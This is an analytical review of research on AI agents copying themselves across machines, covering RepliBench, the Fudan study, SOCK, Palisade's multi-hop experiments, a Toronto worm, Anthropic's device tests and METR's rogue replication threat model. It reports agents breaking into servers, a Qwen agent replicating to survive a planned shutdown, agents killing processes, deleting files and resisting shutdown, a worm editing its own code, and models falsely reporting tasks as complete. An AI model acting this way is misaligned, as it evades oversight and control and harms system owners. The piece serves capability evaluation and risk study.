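Better open-weight models will make these distinctions less clear. Egg Syntax expects early personality self-replicators to call leading commercial models, and later ones to run their own models as open ones improve. An agent could then copy its identity files to a new machine, download a model there and stop depending on any provider. It would still need expensive chips, so Egg Syntax thinks there will be places where only agents that call a model hosted elsewhere can survive. Self-spreading text can also blur into the other kinds if it rewrites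 so much of an agent's identity files that the recipient becomes nearly a copy of the sender.

The worm that Guan and colleagues built copies both its agent and an open-weight model to captured machines that can run the model. Machines too weak to run it, including small internet-connected devices, get only the agent, which sends its requests to a captured machine that has the model. Like Alice's agent, a copy on one of these devices relies on somebody else's server, but there is no company that can cut it off by closing an account.

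## Tests in which the agent is given somewhere to copy itself

A complete test of self-replication would cover everything from finding a machine to keeping a copy running on it for weeks, and nobody can safely let an agent try that on the open Internet. Some researchers instead give the agent a machine and a login and ask it to set up a copy there. Others test the skills it would need one at a time.

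### The first tests, in 2023

To test separate skills, Kinniment and colleagues built four simple agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on Claude, and gave each of them 12 tasks. One of the easiest was to find a password in a computer's files. In harder ones, an agent had to install a small open-weight model on a rented server, or write a script to restart itself whenever its machine rebooted. The researchers thought all 12 tasks were easier than ARA, so an agent capable of ARA in the real world should be able to complete most or all of them.

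The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often made sensible plans and carried out many of the steps, but they could not recover when something went wrong. One agent that was supposed to research a particular person researched someone else with the same name and based the rest of its work on that mistake.

Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from capable of ARA, but did not extend that conclusion to the next generation of models, or even to the same models with further training or a better harness. The researchers made most of the tasks easier by supplying accounts with online services, because agents often failed to open their own. But each agent attempted each task only once, and might have done better on a second or third try.

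### RepliBench

AISI designed RepliBench by working backwards from the outcome. Its researchers adapted fault tree analysis, which engineers use to trace the ways a system could fail. They put autonomous replication at the top of the tree, divided it into the things an agent would need, and went on dividing until each branch ended in something they could test. The AISI post that introduced RepliBench gives examples from each of the four main branches:

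- obtaining weights: copying a model's weights off a server, against security of varying strength;
- replicating onto new computers: setting up a model and harness across a network of machines;
- obtaining resources: signing up for an account with a cloud provider;
- persistence: building software that manages a network of machines, to a fixed specification.

The branches end in 20 families of tasks, 86 tasks in total. Everything ran in a sandbox, and AISI used simulated cloud providers and payment processors where it could.

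Published descriptions of RepliBench give different figures for some of these numbers. AISI's conference abstract has 20 task families, while the abstract on its website has "201" because a footnote mark after the 20 lost its formatting. The abstracts mention five models, but the introductory post mentions seven and charts the best five, so AISI probably ran seven and reported five.

The scores use a measure called pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts at a task succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, then

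pass@10 = 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

A model can reach a pass@10 score of 50% on a task if it succeeds in only about 6.7% of attempts, or about one in 15. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest variants of 9. Pass@10 is a sensible measure if a real agent could keep trying unnoticed, but it is a poor guide to what would happen in a single run.

The models were good at renting machines from cloud providers, writing programs that spread themselves, and copying model weights when security was simple. They struggled with more realistic security and with setting up an agent that would keep running reliably. AISI concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving quickly.

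Some of the low scores may reflect reluctance rather than inability. AISI saw models report a task as finished when they had done nothing, refuse after noticing that the environment was simulated, and skip parts of a task that seemed unethical. An agent can sometimes learn a lot about its environment. In April 2026 AISI reported that an OpenClaw agent in a sandbox had identified the institute by name, despite precautions, and worked out who one of the human operators was.

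AISI intended RepliBench mainly to rule out replication, but agents differ in which skills they need to replicate. An open-weight model does not need to take its weights from a guarded server. An agent that already has a company's cloud login does not need to pass the identity checks that every model in RepliBench failed. A low score on either skill is therefore evidence against replication only for agents that need that skill.

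AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives later figures for 11 of the 20 families. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. AISI describes these as success rates, so they may not be comparable with the earlier pass@10 scores. The leading models were still best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and weaker at installing copies and keeping them running. AISI adds in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model would try to replicate without being asked.

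AISI had published no newer RepliBench scores by late October 2026, so the public scores were for models more than a year old. Those scores may also have understated what the models could do. In mid-2026 AISI reported that agents' measured capability changes when testers raise the usual cap on agents' computing.

### The Fudan study

Pan and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, tested replication from beginning to end. They put 32 language models, with between 1.7 and 123 billion parameters, into the same harness. Each agent ran in a container, an isolated environment that behaves much like a separate machine. The prompt told it to replicate itself as a new running instance in a second container, and supplied the address and login details for requesting one. It did not explain how to make the copy. The agent had to:

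1. log in and obtain the second container;
2. transfer its weights and harness;
3. install the necessary software, some of which the researchers had deliberately left off the list of requirements, and start the model;
4. start the harness, so that the copy could accept requests.

A trial ended when the copy was running or when time ran out (two hours for the larger models, 40 minutes for the smaller ones). A tester then sent the copy a greeting to check that it answered. Each model had ten trials, with both containers reset in between.

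Eleven of the 32 models made a working copy of themselves at least once, and the two best did so in seven out of ten trials. The smallest of the eleven, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, has about 14 billion parameters. Pan and colleagues give its success rate as 30% in their results and 10% in their introduction, and do not explain the difference.

A few of the other 21 models could probably have replicated with more attempts, since a model that succeeds one time in ten would fail ten trials in a row about 35% of the time. More capable models tended to succeed more often. The correlation between success and scores on LiveBench, a broad test of language models, was 0.69, and no model that scored 39 or below replicated. The newest model in the study came out in January 2025, and small open-weight models have improved a great deal since.

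Pan and colleagues' result was surprising because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had recently tested stronger models on similar skills and found that they could do few of the key tasks. Pan and colleagues think the companies' harnesses failed to bring out what the models could do, but they could not check this because the companies had not published enough detail. The tasks also differed. DeepMind's agents had to deal with Google's cloud service and OpenAI's to set up a Bitcoin wallet, whereas the Fudan agents only had to use a simplified login service with a username and password they already had.

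The study also includes an agent that copied itself "without explicit instructions". The agent, running on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, had a file describing an upgrade that would permanently shut it down. Its instructions were to analyse the file, try to keep the system running and preserve its ongoing processes during the upgrade. It reasoned that a shutdown would interrupt those processes, and set up a copy of itself on a new server. Nobody had told it to make a copy, so the quoted phrase is true in a narrow sense, but copying is an obvious way to follow an instruction to keep the system running. The file may also have suggested the idea, since it gave the risk of self-replication as the reason for the shutdown. Pan and colleagues describe a single run, which is too little to show how often an agent would respond like this.

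### SOCK's levels and scores

Most of the SOCK tests that Raizada and colleagues built require something much easier than the Fudan study did. No task involves copying weights, and the containers had 2 gigabytes of memory, too little to run a large model.

SOCK grades tasks from 0 to 5 on two scales, replication and persistence. The top level of replication is managing copies across many systems. On the persistence scale, a copy at level 0 stops when the program that started it stops, at level 1 it keeps running in the background, and at level 2 a scheduler restarts it at set times. Higher levels embed the copy deeper in the machine, reaching the hardware at level 5. The five tasks go no higher than level 2 on either scale, and none requires level 2 on both. An agent could get the top marks available without making a copy that was on another machine and survived a restart.

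Each task also receives an R-score between 0 and 100. This has nothing to do with the reproduction number, also written R, which is the average number of working copies one agent makes before someone removes it. With the constants that Raizada and colleagues chose, the formula is

R-score = 100 × *g* × *D* × *V* × *S* × *I* × e^(−*P*)

Here *g* is 1 for a success and at most one half for a failure. *D* rises with the number of generations of copies, though SOCK allows only one. *V* measures speed, and is one half for an agent that takes exactly the expected time. *S* is higher the less the agent does that a monitor would notice, and *I* combines marks for reasoning, tool use and error recovery. The last term is a penalty for using resources such as memory and disk space. It simplifies to 1/(1 + *x*), where *x* is the sum of the fractions of each budget that the agent used, so an agent that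 used up one budget and nothing else would lose half its score.

A model's overall R-score is the geometric mean of its five task scores, so one very low score pulls the whole result down. Gemini-2.5-pro passed all five tasks but finished last, with 7.58, which Raizada and colleagues attribute to two slow runs that went far over budget. Gemini-2.5-flash, which also passed all five, tied for first place at 52.76 with claude-3.5-sonnet, which passed two. Raizada and colleagues do not explain the tie, and it would be a remarkable coincidence for models with such different results to match to two decimal places. The number of tasks passed is a more useful measure of whether a model can copy itself than the R-score, although each model attempted each task only once.

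### From separate skills to the whole task

It is tempting to read a set of high scores on separate skills as a high score on replication. Suppose replication takes five steps and an agent succeeds at each of them 80% of the time. If the steps are independent, its chance of completing all five is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

or about one in three. Retries change this considerably. If the agent can try each step a second time, its chance at each step rises to 96% and its chance of completing all five to 82%. If it can only start again from the beginning, three full attempts give it a 70% chance of at least one success.

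The same arithmetic makes pass@10 scores look less alarming. An agent with a pass@10 score of 50% on each of five necessary skills would complete the chain only about 3% of the time, even with ten attempts at every step. With one attempt at each step, it would have less than a one in 700,000 chance.

Assuming that the steps are independent is convenient but probably wrong. An agent that works out early how its own software is arranged will find all the later steps easier, so its successes will tend to come in the same runs. In the extreme case, where the successes at all five steps fall in the same runs, it completes the whole task 80% of the time. But a mistake in one step can also surface several steps later, when the agent has forgotten what it did. If the failures at the five steps all fell in different runs, the agent would never finish, because five failure rates of 20% add up to 100%.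 Success rates of 80% on five separate steps are therefore compatible with any rate from 0% to 80% on the whole task, and only a test of the whole task can narrow that range.

Retrying helps only if the agent notices that it has failed and the failure leaves its situation mostly unchanged. A model that reports an unfinished task as complete has not noticed the failure. In one Fudan trial, an agent tried several wrong ways of starting the model before it found the right one, and the failed commands only took time. An agent outside a test that spent its money on an unsuitable machine, or got its account locked, might not be able to try again.

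Some recent evidence suggests that combining the steps is a separate difficulty. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, Zhou and Freeman (2026) found that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when doing them in sequence. A model with 9 billion parameters, for example, got inference running on eight of nine types of hardware. GLM-5.2, a stronger open-weight model, could complete the whole process in a test simplified by removing some security steps, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match it by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

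This seems to conflict with the Fudan study, in which a 14-billion-parameter model from 2024 completed every step. The likely explanation is that "end to end" tests start and finish at different points, and the Fudan agents had an easier sequence, on machines the researchers had prepared for them.

Uuk and colleagues compared the Fudan study with RepliBench and rated the overall evidence for autonomous replication "speculative", because one study supports it and the other counts against it. They thought both studies measured what they set out to measure reasonably well, but had reservations about how much of the ability each covered and how far the results would apply in the real world. These reservations are fair. But the two results conflict less than the rating implies, because a model can copy itself into a container that it has a login for and still be unable to open an account or keep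 a machine for a month.

### What a supplied machine leaves out

An agent that has to find its own machine must pay for one, persuade someone to provide it or break in, as Air and colleagues had their agents do. The machine must also be able to run the agent's model. The Fudan researchers gave the second container a suitable chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The largest models in the study would have needed 246 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so the researchers must have compressed them beforehand. The agent's folder included scripts for starting the model, so the agent only had to find the right one and work out how to run it. Both containers were on the same physical server, so the weights never had to cross the Internet.

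In a harder version of the test, Pan and colleagues filled up the second container's disk and had other programs occupy the network connections that the copy needed. The agent shut down those programs and deleted files to make room. This counted as adapting to a difficult environment, and it did no harm because nobody else was using the container. On a company's server, the people who relied on those programs would probably have complained within the hour, and an engineer would have found the copy while looking for the cause. A test that lets an agent disrupt its environment in this way therefore overstates how long its copies would last. It may also understate the damage, since the deleted files would be gone even if the copy were removed.

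The Fudan test also ended as soon as the copy answered a greeting, so it could not show how long the copy would keep running. In one further run, Pan and colleagues told the agent to prevent anyone from shutting it down. It set up a background program that restarted it whenever the researchers stopped it. This is a standard way to keep online services running, and it would not have stopped someone from deleting the whole container.

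Most of these agents had broad permissions. Those in the Fudan study could run any command, as could those in SOCK by default. Many commercial agents have to ask a person before doing anything risky, or work in a sandbox with no access to other machines. An agent with the same model but fewer permissions might fail at the first step.

The tests give the agent a login and a machine that will accept the copy. This is much more like the situation of the engineer's coding agent, which has a valid login and which nobody will check until the morning, than that of an escaped agent with no money, no account and people looking for it. The coding agent might even have an easier job than the Fudan agents, because if it calls a company's model, it has no weights to move.

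## Experiments in which copies spread from machine to machine

In 2026, three groups of researchers ran experiments in which they didn't give the agent a login for the next machine. Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, published theirs in May. Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, followed in June, and Zhou and Freeman in October. All three groups told their agents to spread and made the machines easy to get into, so the experiments measure whether agents can spread when told to, not whether they would do so unasked.

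### From breaking in to a running copy

Air and colleagues divided the job into eight milestones. The agent first had to get into the target server:

1. find the web application running on it;
2. obtain a username and password;
3. log in;
4. gain full control.

It then had to make the copy:

5. find the model's weights on its own machine;
6. transfer them to the target;
7. start the software that runs the model;
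8. get an answer from the new copy.

The Claude and GPT agents installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, because they had no access to their own weights. These are the results for the newest Claude and GPT models in the study and for all four Qwen models:

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals | Success rate over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 73% |
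| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Excluding refusals matters most for GPT-5.4, which refused more than half the time. Its weights are not public, so outside users cannot simply train the refusals out, and the 15% figure, which includes refusals, is a better estimate of what they would get from it. That figure also depends on the mix of wordings the researchers used for the request.

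GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B both score 33%, but there were too few runs to show that they are equally good. Either model's true rate could be from a little over 20% to nearly 50%.

The stronger models usually took control of the server, but most of their runs failed at a later step. GPT-5.4 took control in 34 of the 36 runs it did not refuse and transferred the weights in 29, but got the model running in 12. Claude Opus 4.5 took control in all 37 of the runs it did not refuse and produced six working copies. The Qwen models failed more often at the break-in. Qwen3.6-27B took control in 28 of 48 runs, and 16 of those 28 ended in a working copy.

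Qwen3.5-122B-A10B often failed between breaking in and completing the copy. Air and colleagues had its agent break in and then start a second agent to do the copying, because a single agent might run out of context, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. In half of the 30 runs in which the first agent gained control, the second agent never started. When the second agent started but failed, the researchers mostly blame a full context or a transfer that took too long, and they distinguish these failures from limits of capability. That distinction is generous, because an agent spreading across real servers would also have to cope with slow connections and a limited context. However, a better harness could make both problems less common, and the researchers had not adapted theirs to the task.

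Success rates rose quickly across successive Claude Opus models. Opus 4, released in May 2025, produced a working copy in 6% of its runs. Opus 4.5, released six months later, did so in 16% of the runs it did not refuse, and Opus 4.6, released three months after that, in 81%. Opus 4 already took control of the server in every run, so all the improvement came in setting up the copy. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never produced a working copy.

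### Chains of copies

To test whether copies could make further copies, Air and colleagues saved the state of a server after a successful run and started a new series of runs from it against a different target. On the second hop, copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 10 of 114 runs (9%). On the third, they succeeded in 6 of the 94 runs they did not refuse (6%).

The falling rates do not show that the copies were getting worse. They gained control of their targets in 94% and 96% of those runs, compared with 64% for the original, although the targets had different flaws and may have been easier. As before, most of the failures came in setting up the next copy. But a lineage that gets only one attempt at each hop would complete all three about once in a thousand tries, since

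0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.001

The researchers reached the third hop by making hundreds of attempts from saved copies. A chain of copies spreading outside the laboratory would need its own way to retry failed attempts.

The copies refused in none of the 114 runs on the second hop but in 327 of 421 on the third, although the weights had not changed. Air and colleagues attribute the refusals to the name of the target application, which appeared in the prompt, and they added an alternative target with a different name. If they are right, an application's name can decide whether a lineage continues, which makes refusals an unreliable barrier, though they would still slow a lineage down.

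In a separate experiment without the saved copies, the researchers rented four machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave one prompt to an agent running on Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian machine. The agent broke into the American machine, copied its weights, harness and prompt there, and started the copy. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the next copy to the Indian one. The three hops took 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. Nobody intervened until the researchers ended the experiment, when the last copy was still working.

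This is the clearest demonstration so far of a language model copying itself in full from one machine to the next. It shows that such a chain is possible, but one completed chain is not enough to estimate how often chains would succeed. If Qwen3.6-27B's success rate of one in three on the first target applied at every hop, about one chain in 27 would reach India.

The researchers also made sure that no agent needed to look for its next target. On each machine, the name in the prompt pointed to the next server in the chain, so the same prompt worked unchanged at every hop. Each server had a data-centre chip with at least 80 gigabytes of memory, enough to run the model. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck to replication on the open Internet is probably finding servers that have such chips and that an agent can reach and break into.

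### A worm that looked for its own targets

Guan and colleagues left part of that search to the agent. They built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that resembled a company's network, with servers, workstations and small internet-connected devices running Windows and several kinds of Linux. The worm started on one attacking machine without a map of the network or a list of its weaknesses. It had to scan for machines, choose one, find a weakness in it, take control and install a copy of itself.

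The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each. In an average run, the worm:

- correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses;
- took full control of 23.1 machines;
- copied itself to 20.4 machines.

The longest lineage in an average run was about five generations, and the longest in any run was seven.

Guan and colleagues write that the worm took control of 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 machines out of 33 is 70.0%. Dividing 23.1 by 31.3 gives 73.8%, so their figure is probably a share of the weaknesses identified. Their other percentage is correct, since 20.4 machines out of 33 is 61.8%. This small error does not affect their conclusion.

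Once the Toronto worm controlled a machine, it installed a copy 88% of the time. GPT-5.4 did so in 35% of the cases in which it controlled Palisade's server. The worm succeeded more often even though it ran on an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single chip. But it had days to retry, and many of its copies were much easier to install because they did not include a model.

#### How the copies shared a model

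Language models usually run on graphics processors. Copies on machines without a powerful enough graphics processor had no model of their own and sent their requests to one on a captured machine. If that machine became overloaded or went offline, they sent the requests to another.

At the start of each run, the worm had not captured any machine on the network that could run the model, so the researchers ran it on machines outside the network. These stood for victims of an earlier stage of the attack. As the worm captured graphics processors inside the network, they took over more of the inference. The experiment therefore shows that the worm could move onto stolen computing power, but not that it could start without any. On a network with no suitable graphics processors, every copy would have kept depending on the outside machines.

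A copy on a small device counts as a working copy because it can keep working after the machine that installed it is gone. But it still needs at least one machine that runs the model. If only two or three of twenty captured machines have a model, they may be a much less robust population than twenty copies that each have their own weights.

#### How much the harness did

The Palisade researchers used general-purpose harnesses, mostly ones programmers use to write code. Guan and colleagues built a harness specifically for the task, and much of the worm's persistence came from it. The harness took the model through eight phases, from scanning the network to launching a copy, and checked that the model had achieved each phase's aim before letting it start the next. The checks were necessary because small models sometimes act as though they have gained access before they have.

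Within a phase, the harness made separate calls to the same model, each with different instructions, to propose a plan, compare it with what had already failed, choose an action, summarise the result and judge whether the agent was making progress. After several failures in a row, the harness made the model try a different approach. If the agent used up its allowance of steps, it could move on to another machine.

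Guan and colleagues argue that small models did badly in earlier tests largely because they lacked knowledge, and that their judgement was already good enough. The researchers' harness gave the model technical information when it needed it, including public notices of newly discovered flaws. The worm exploited three flaws that became public in 2026, after the model's training had ended. This partly supports the argument, but the researchers also gave the model ready-made tools for jobs it was bad at, such as moving files and keeping several connections open.

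The worm did not need to plan beyond the next machine to do this, and its copies cooperated without having to decide to. Each copy reserved a target before working on it, so that no two copies attacked the same machine, and shared the passwords it found with the others. The Morris worm had no way to reserve a machine, which is partly why its copies accumulated on the same machines.

Single attempts often failed, and Guan and colleagues call an individual agent's attacks "fundamentally fragile". The worm spread because surviving copies kept returning to difficult machines until something worked. Expansion of this kind can succeed even when each step is unreliable, as long as failed attempts do little to hinder it. On the test network they hardly hindered it at all, because no one was watching for them.

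The worm occasionally changed its own code after a failed attempt, although nobody had told it to improve itself. It could have changed any safeguard within its reach in the same way, so the researchers used the system that ran the virtual machines to keep it isolated. They also left out features for hiding the worm, and withheld the model's name and much of the harness from the published version. Withholding these details was sensible, but it makes it hard for outsiders to judge how much skill it would take to build another worm.

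Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, introduced the result in his newsletter, *Import AI 467*, by saying that self-sustaining, self-replicating AI viruses "are here". This is true in a laboratory, but all 33 machines there had at least one weakness planted by the researchers, and none ran software that actively defends against intruders. Guan and colleagues accept that a real network would mix vulnerable machines with well-protected ones. They tested whether the worm could work out how to attack a variety of machines, but not whether it could find a few weak ones among many or avoid being caught.

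### Household devices

Most devices connected to the Internet could not hold the models that spread in either of those experiments. Zhou and Freeman looked at whether a replicator could manage with cheap hardware. They reported several tests together. No AI spread itself across a room full of television boxes, though readers could easily get that impression by combining the tests.

In the hardware test, a 9-billion-parameter model got inference running on eight of nine types of machine. Each type needed different software and produced different errors. According to *Claude团队又搞事*, a report from the Chinese business news site 华尔街见闻, the agent was Qwen3.5-9B and the model it installed was Llama-3.1-8B, so it was not copying itself. The result is still important because many of the Palisade agents' runs failed when they tried to set up inference. An agent that can set it up on a Mac, a gaming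 computer and a small robotics board could spread to many more machines.

Small models also did better when they could leave notes for later copies. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that success at setting up inference rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. A lineage could therefore become more capable without any change in its weights, if the notes are accurate and are preserved during copying.

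Zhou and Freeman bought 15 off-brand Android television boxes, for about $55 each, to test how fast a model would run on them. Each box had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little for the model they chose, a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4. They split the model up by hand and put a piece on each box, so the test involved no self-replication. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, a 100-token command takes more than four minutes and 1,000 tokens of reasoning take 43 minutes.

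The researchers also considered what a large number of such boxes could do. Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices, mostly cheap Android boxes and routers, had more than two million at its peak. In groups of 15, these could run about 133,000 copies of the model. 华尔街见闻 reports an estimate that the copies would together produce 80,000 tokens a second, about as much as 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. The measured speed implies a lower total of around 52,000, which is still equivalent to a few dozen of those chips. Zhou and Freeman take such networks seriously because two million hijacked devices would be far harder to switch off than a few dozen chips in one building.

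In a different test, a worm copied itself across eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices inside a firewalled network. The researchers planted it on one machine and told it to find the others, transfer itself and set up a working model on each. With GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, directing it, the worm reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model in the test completed the whole process.

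Two features made the test easier than spreading among real devices. Every machine had an open connection that required no login, so Zhou and Freeman describe the results as an upper bound. GLM-5.2 was also too large for the machines, so it ran on a separate server, as The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) explains. The model it installed on each device had only 8 billion parameters. If someone had unplugged the server, the devices would have kept their small models but lost the one directing the copying.

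#### The forecast for small models

Zhou and Freeman forecast that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, though they call this a rough estimate. Such a model could complete the copying process on devices that need no login, but this is still some way short of spreading among devices that strangers own.

It would remove one important limitation, however, because a model of that size could run on a group of devices like the television boxes and direct its own copying from there. Copying would be slow. If setting up one copy took 100,000 tokens, a group of boxes generating 0.39 tokens a second would need three days just to produce them. Zhou and Freeman also expect such a population to take days to double.

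A model that fits on one cheap device can do much less. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) put a version of Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters on a small home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory and gave it three devices to control. The model tried to switch on a garage light that did not exist. It had only a ninth as many parameters as the model in Anthropic's hardware test, so this result is weak evidence about the forecast, but it suggests why Zhou and Freeman spread a larger model over 15 machines.

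### What the researchers made easier

The three copying experiments simplified different parts of the problem:

| | Air and colleagues | Guan and colleagues | Zhou and Freeman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the next machine | Researchers supplied its address | Worm scanned a network of 33 | Worm searched a network of 8 |
| Getting in | One planted flaw on each server | At least one planted weakness on each machine | Open connection with no login |
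| Computing power | Suitable chips on every server | Captured graphics processors served the other machines, after an outside supply at the start | Separate server ran the directing model |
| What arrived | Qwen's weights and a harness | The agent, with a model where the machine could run one | A smaller model than the one in charge |

An agent that can match the best result in each row separately might not be able to match them all in one run. Guan and colleagues' worm found its own targets, Palisade's agents copied their full weights across three continents, and GLM-5.2, in Anthropic's test, set up working models on much weaker machines. The harness that made the Toronto worm persistent would need changes before it could work on television boxes.

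Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, thinks Anthropic's experiment does not show self-replication. Nolan reports his objections that the researchers' own software launched the programs, that the instructions told them to spread, and that the target machines had no login. Kurtzer wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". The Dispute Index records similar criticism from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register, a technology news site.

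Kurtzer is right that this was not self-replication in the strict sense, because the model that directed the copying never copied itself. The missing login is also a serious gap, although many cheap devices are badly secured. His objection to the instructions is weaker, because researchers testing a capability have to ask for the behaviour, and a criminal who released a worm would give it instructions too.

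Zhou and Freeman had conceded much of this in their original post. Saxton quotes them as writing, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator", and they claimed that small models may be months away from being capable enough. The disagreement is mostly about whether a simplified test is good evidence for that forecast. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, took a middle view and called the post a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

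Air and colleagues acknowledge that a similar objection applies to Palisade's targets. Real servers usually have several layers of defence, and real web applications rarely store a login for the whole machine where an intruder can read it. They reply that other researchers are already measuring how well agents can attack better-defended systems, and that Palisade mainly wanted to know what an agent could do after a successful attack.

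This is a fair answer for the second half of the process, because moving 119 gigabytes of weights and starting a model is much the same job on a well-defended server as on a badly defended one, as long as nobody notices. But the overall success rates would fall sharply if getting in became difficult. An agent that succeeded at the second half 83% of the time, as Claude Opus 4.6 did, but could break into only one server in a hundred would produce a working copy in fewer than 1% of its attempts.

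An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* was less worried about AI roaming the Internet than about criminals using agents to speed up attacks they already know how to carry out. That seems right for the near future, since criminals can choose the targets and supply the first machines, as the researchers did. But the two dangers overlap, because a criminal's worm that could find its own targets and run its own model would soon be able to spread without the criminal.

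A more convincing test of that danger would put the worm on a network where most machines are secure and give it no outside inference, so that the model on each captured machine, or group of machines, would have to direct the next copy itself. The test would also need someone defending the network, because a worm that succeeds by retrying benefits greatly from seven undisturbed days.

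## How agents obtain money and computing power

In those experiments, researchers provided all the machines the copies ran on, including the ones the worms captured. Outside a laboratory, an agent has to cover its own running costs or get someone else to.

### The agent's budget

Suppose an agent earns *r* dollars an hour and costs *c* dollars an hour to run. It can keep going as long as *r* is greater than *c*. If a copy costs *K* dollars to set up, the agent can pay for one after

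*K* / (*r* − *c*) hours

If an agent earns $3 an hour, costs $2 an hour to run and needs $100 to copy itself, it saves $1 an hour and can afford a copy after 100 hours, or about four days. Small changes in income or cost can greatly change that time. If the agent earned $2.50 an hour, it would need 200 hours. At $2 it would never save enough for a copy, and below $2 it would have to spend its savings to keep running.

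*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same break-even condition and lists the components of *c*: inference, outside tools, server rental and storage, transaction fees, and the cost of failures and retries. The last is easy to underestimate, because an agent that gets paid for one job in ten has to cover ten attempts with one fee. Even an agent whose average income exceeds its costs will stop if its balance reaches zero before a client pays.

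*K* depends on what the agent copies. For an agent like Alice's, which copies a few pages of text to a free server, *K* is close to zero, and the harder problem is earning enough to run two agents instead of one. If a copy runs its own weights on rented chips, most of the expense is hourly rent, which counts toward the copy's *c*.

Some developers deliberately build agents that must pay to keep running. COAI Research's *Position* describes Automaton, an open-source agent from Conway Research with the tagline "If it cannot pay, it stops existing."

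An agent can meet its costs in three main ways:

| Route | Who pays the running costs | Main barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Earning money and renting machines | The agent | Finding customers, and opening accounts that require proof of identity |
| Taking over other people's machines | The machines' owners | The supply of vulnerable machines that can run the model |
| Using resources already granted | An employer or user | Limits on the account, and people who check it |

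### METR's analysis of rogue replication

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) examines the two routes that don't require an employer. It traces events from the emergence of agents that replicate and adapt outside human control to the harm they cause. In between, the agents have to obtain money and computing power and avoid being shut down.

METR found no decisive barrier to self-replicating AI agents acquiring resources. According to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, an AI-written summary, METR thought the agents could earn significant revenue illegally, for example in existing scam markets, and obtain substantial computing power, including graphics processors, through illegitimate channels. METR also thought authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden clusters of these agents.

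Running one agent continuously at $2 an hour costs $17,520 a year, so $1 million a year would keep about 57 agents running. A population of 1,000 would need about $17.5 million a year before it could pay for more copies.

For scams to provide that money, the agents would have to run them from start to finish, including collecting the payments, without a person's help. They would also have to compete with human criminals, who can use the same models and can open a bank account in person. The size of today's scam markets is therefore a high estimate of what agents could earn. Even if no single barrier is decisive, having to overcome several might still stop most agents.

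METR later gave the threat a lower priority. It set aside a specific evaluation threshold for rogue replication and concentrated on measuring adaptation and general autonomy. This seems sensible, because an agent that could run a profitable business on its own would concern evaluators whether or not it spent the profits on copies of itself.

### Earning money and renting machines

RepliBench tested several of the skills this route requires. AISI found that models were very good at spending money. They could navigate cloud providers' websites, rent machines of a suitable size and handle cryptocurrency transactions. They were less good at getting money, though they had some success persuading simulated people to give it to them. Real people might be more or less suspicious than simulated ones.

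Every model AISI tested failed the Know Your Customer check, the identity check that banks and many other financial companies run before opening an account. The test asked for a photograph of an invented identity card and a matching selfie, and some models tried to draw the card out of simple shapes. AISI concluded that agents would face significant barriers in the ordinary financial system unless a person helped them. But image generators improved soon after the test, and AISI expected later models to do much better, so the result is weak evidence about models released since.

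Cryptocurrency lets an agent avoid some of these checks. Qu and colleagues point out that anyone who holds the key to a cryptocurrency wallet controls the money in it without verifying their identity, and that some companies selling access to models or servers accept cryptocurrency. Even an agent with plenty of money could still depend on a single host, which could close its account.

Developers are also making it easier for agents to handle money. AISI examined more than 1,000 published interfaces that connect AI systems to financial tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new interfaces let agents carry out transactions as well as read and analyse data. Holding and spending money is becoming a minor obstacle for agents, but they still have to earn it.

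#### Freelance work

The Remote Labor Index tests whether agents can do freelance projects that people have paid for, in fields including architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators judge whether an agent's work on each project is at least as good as a professional's, as the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains.

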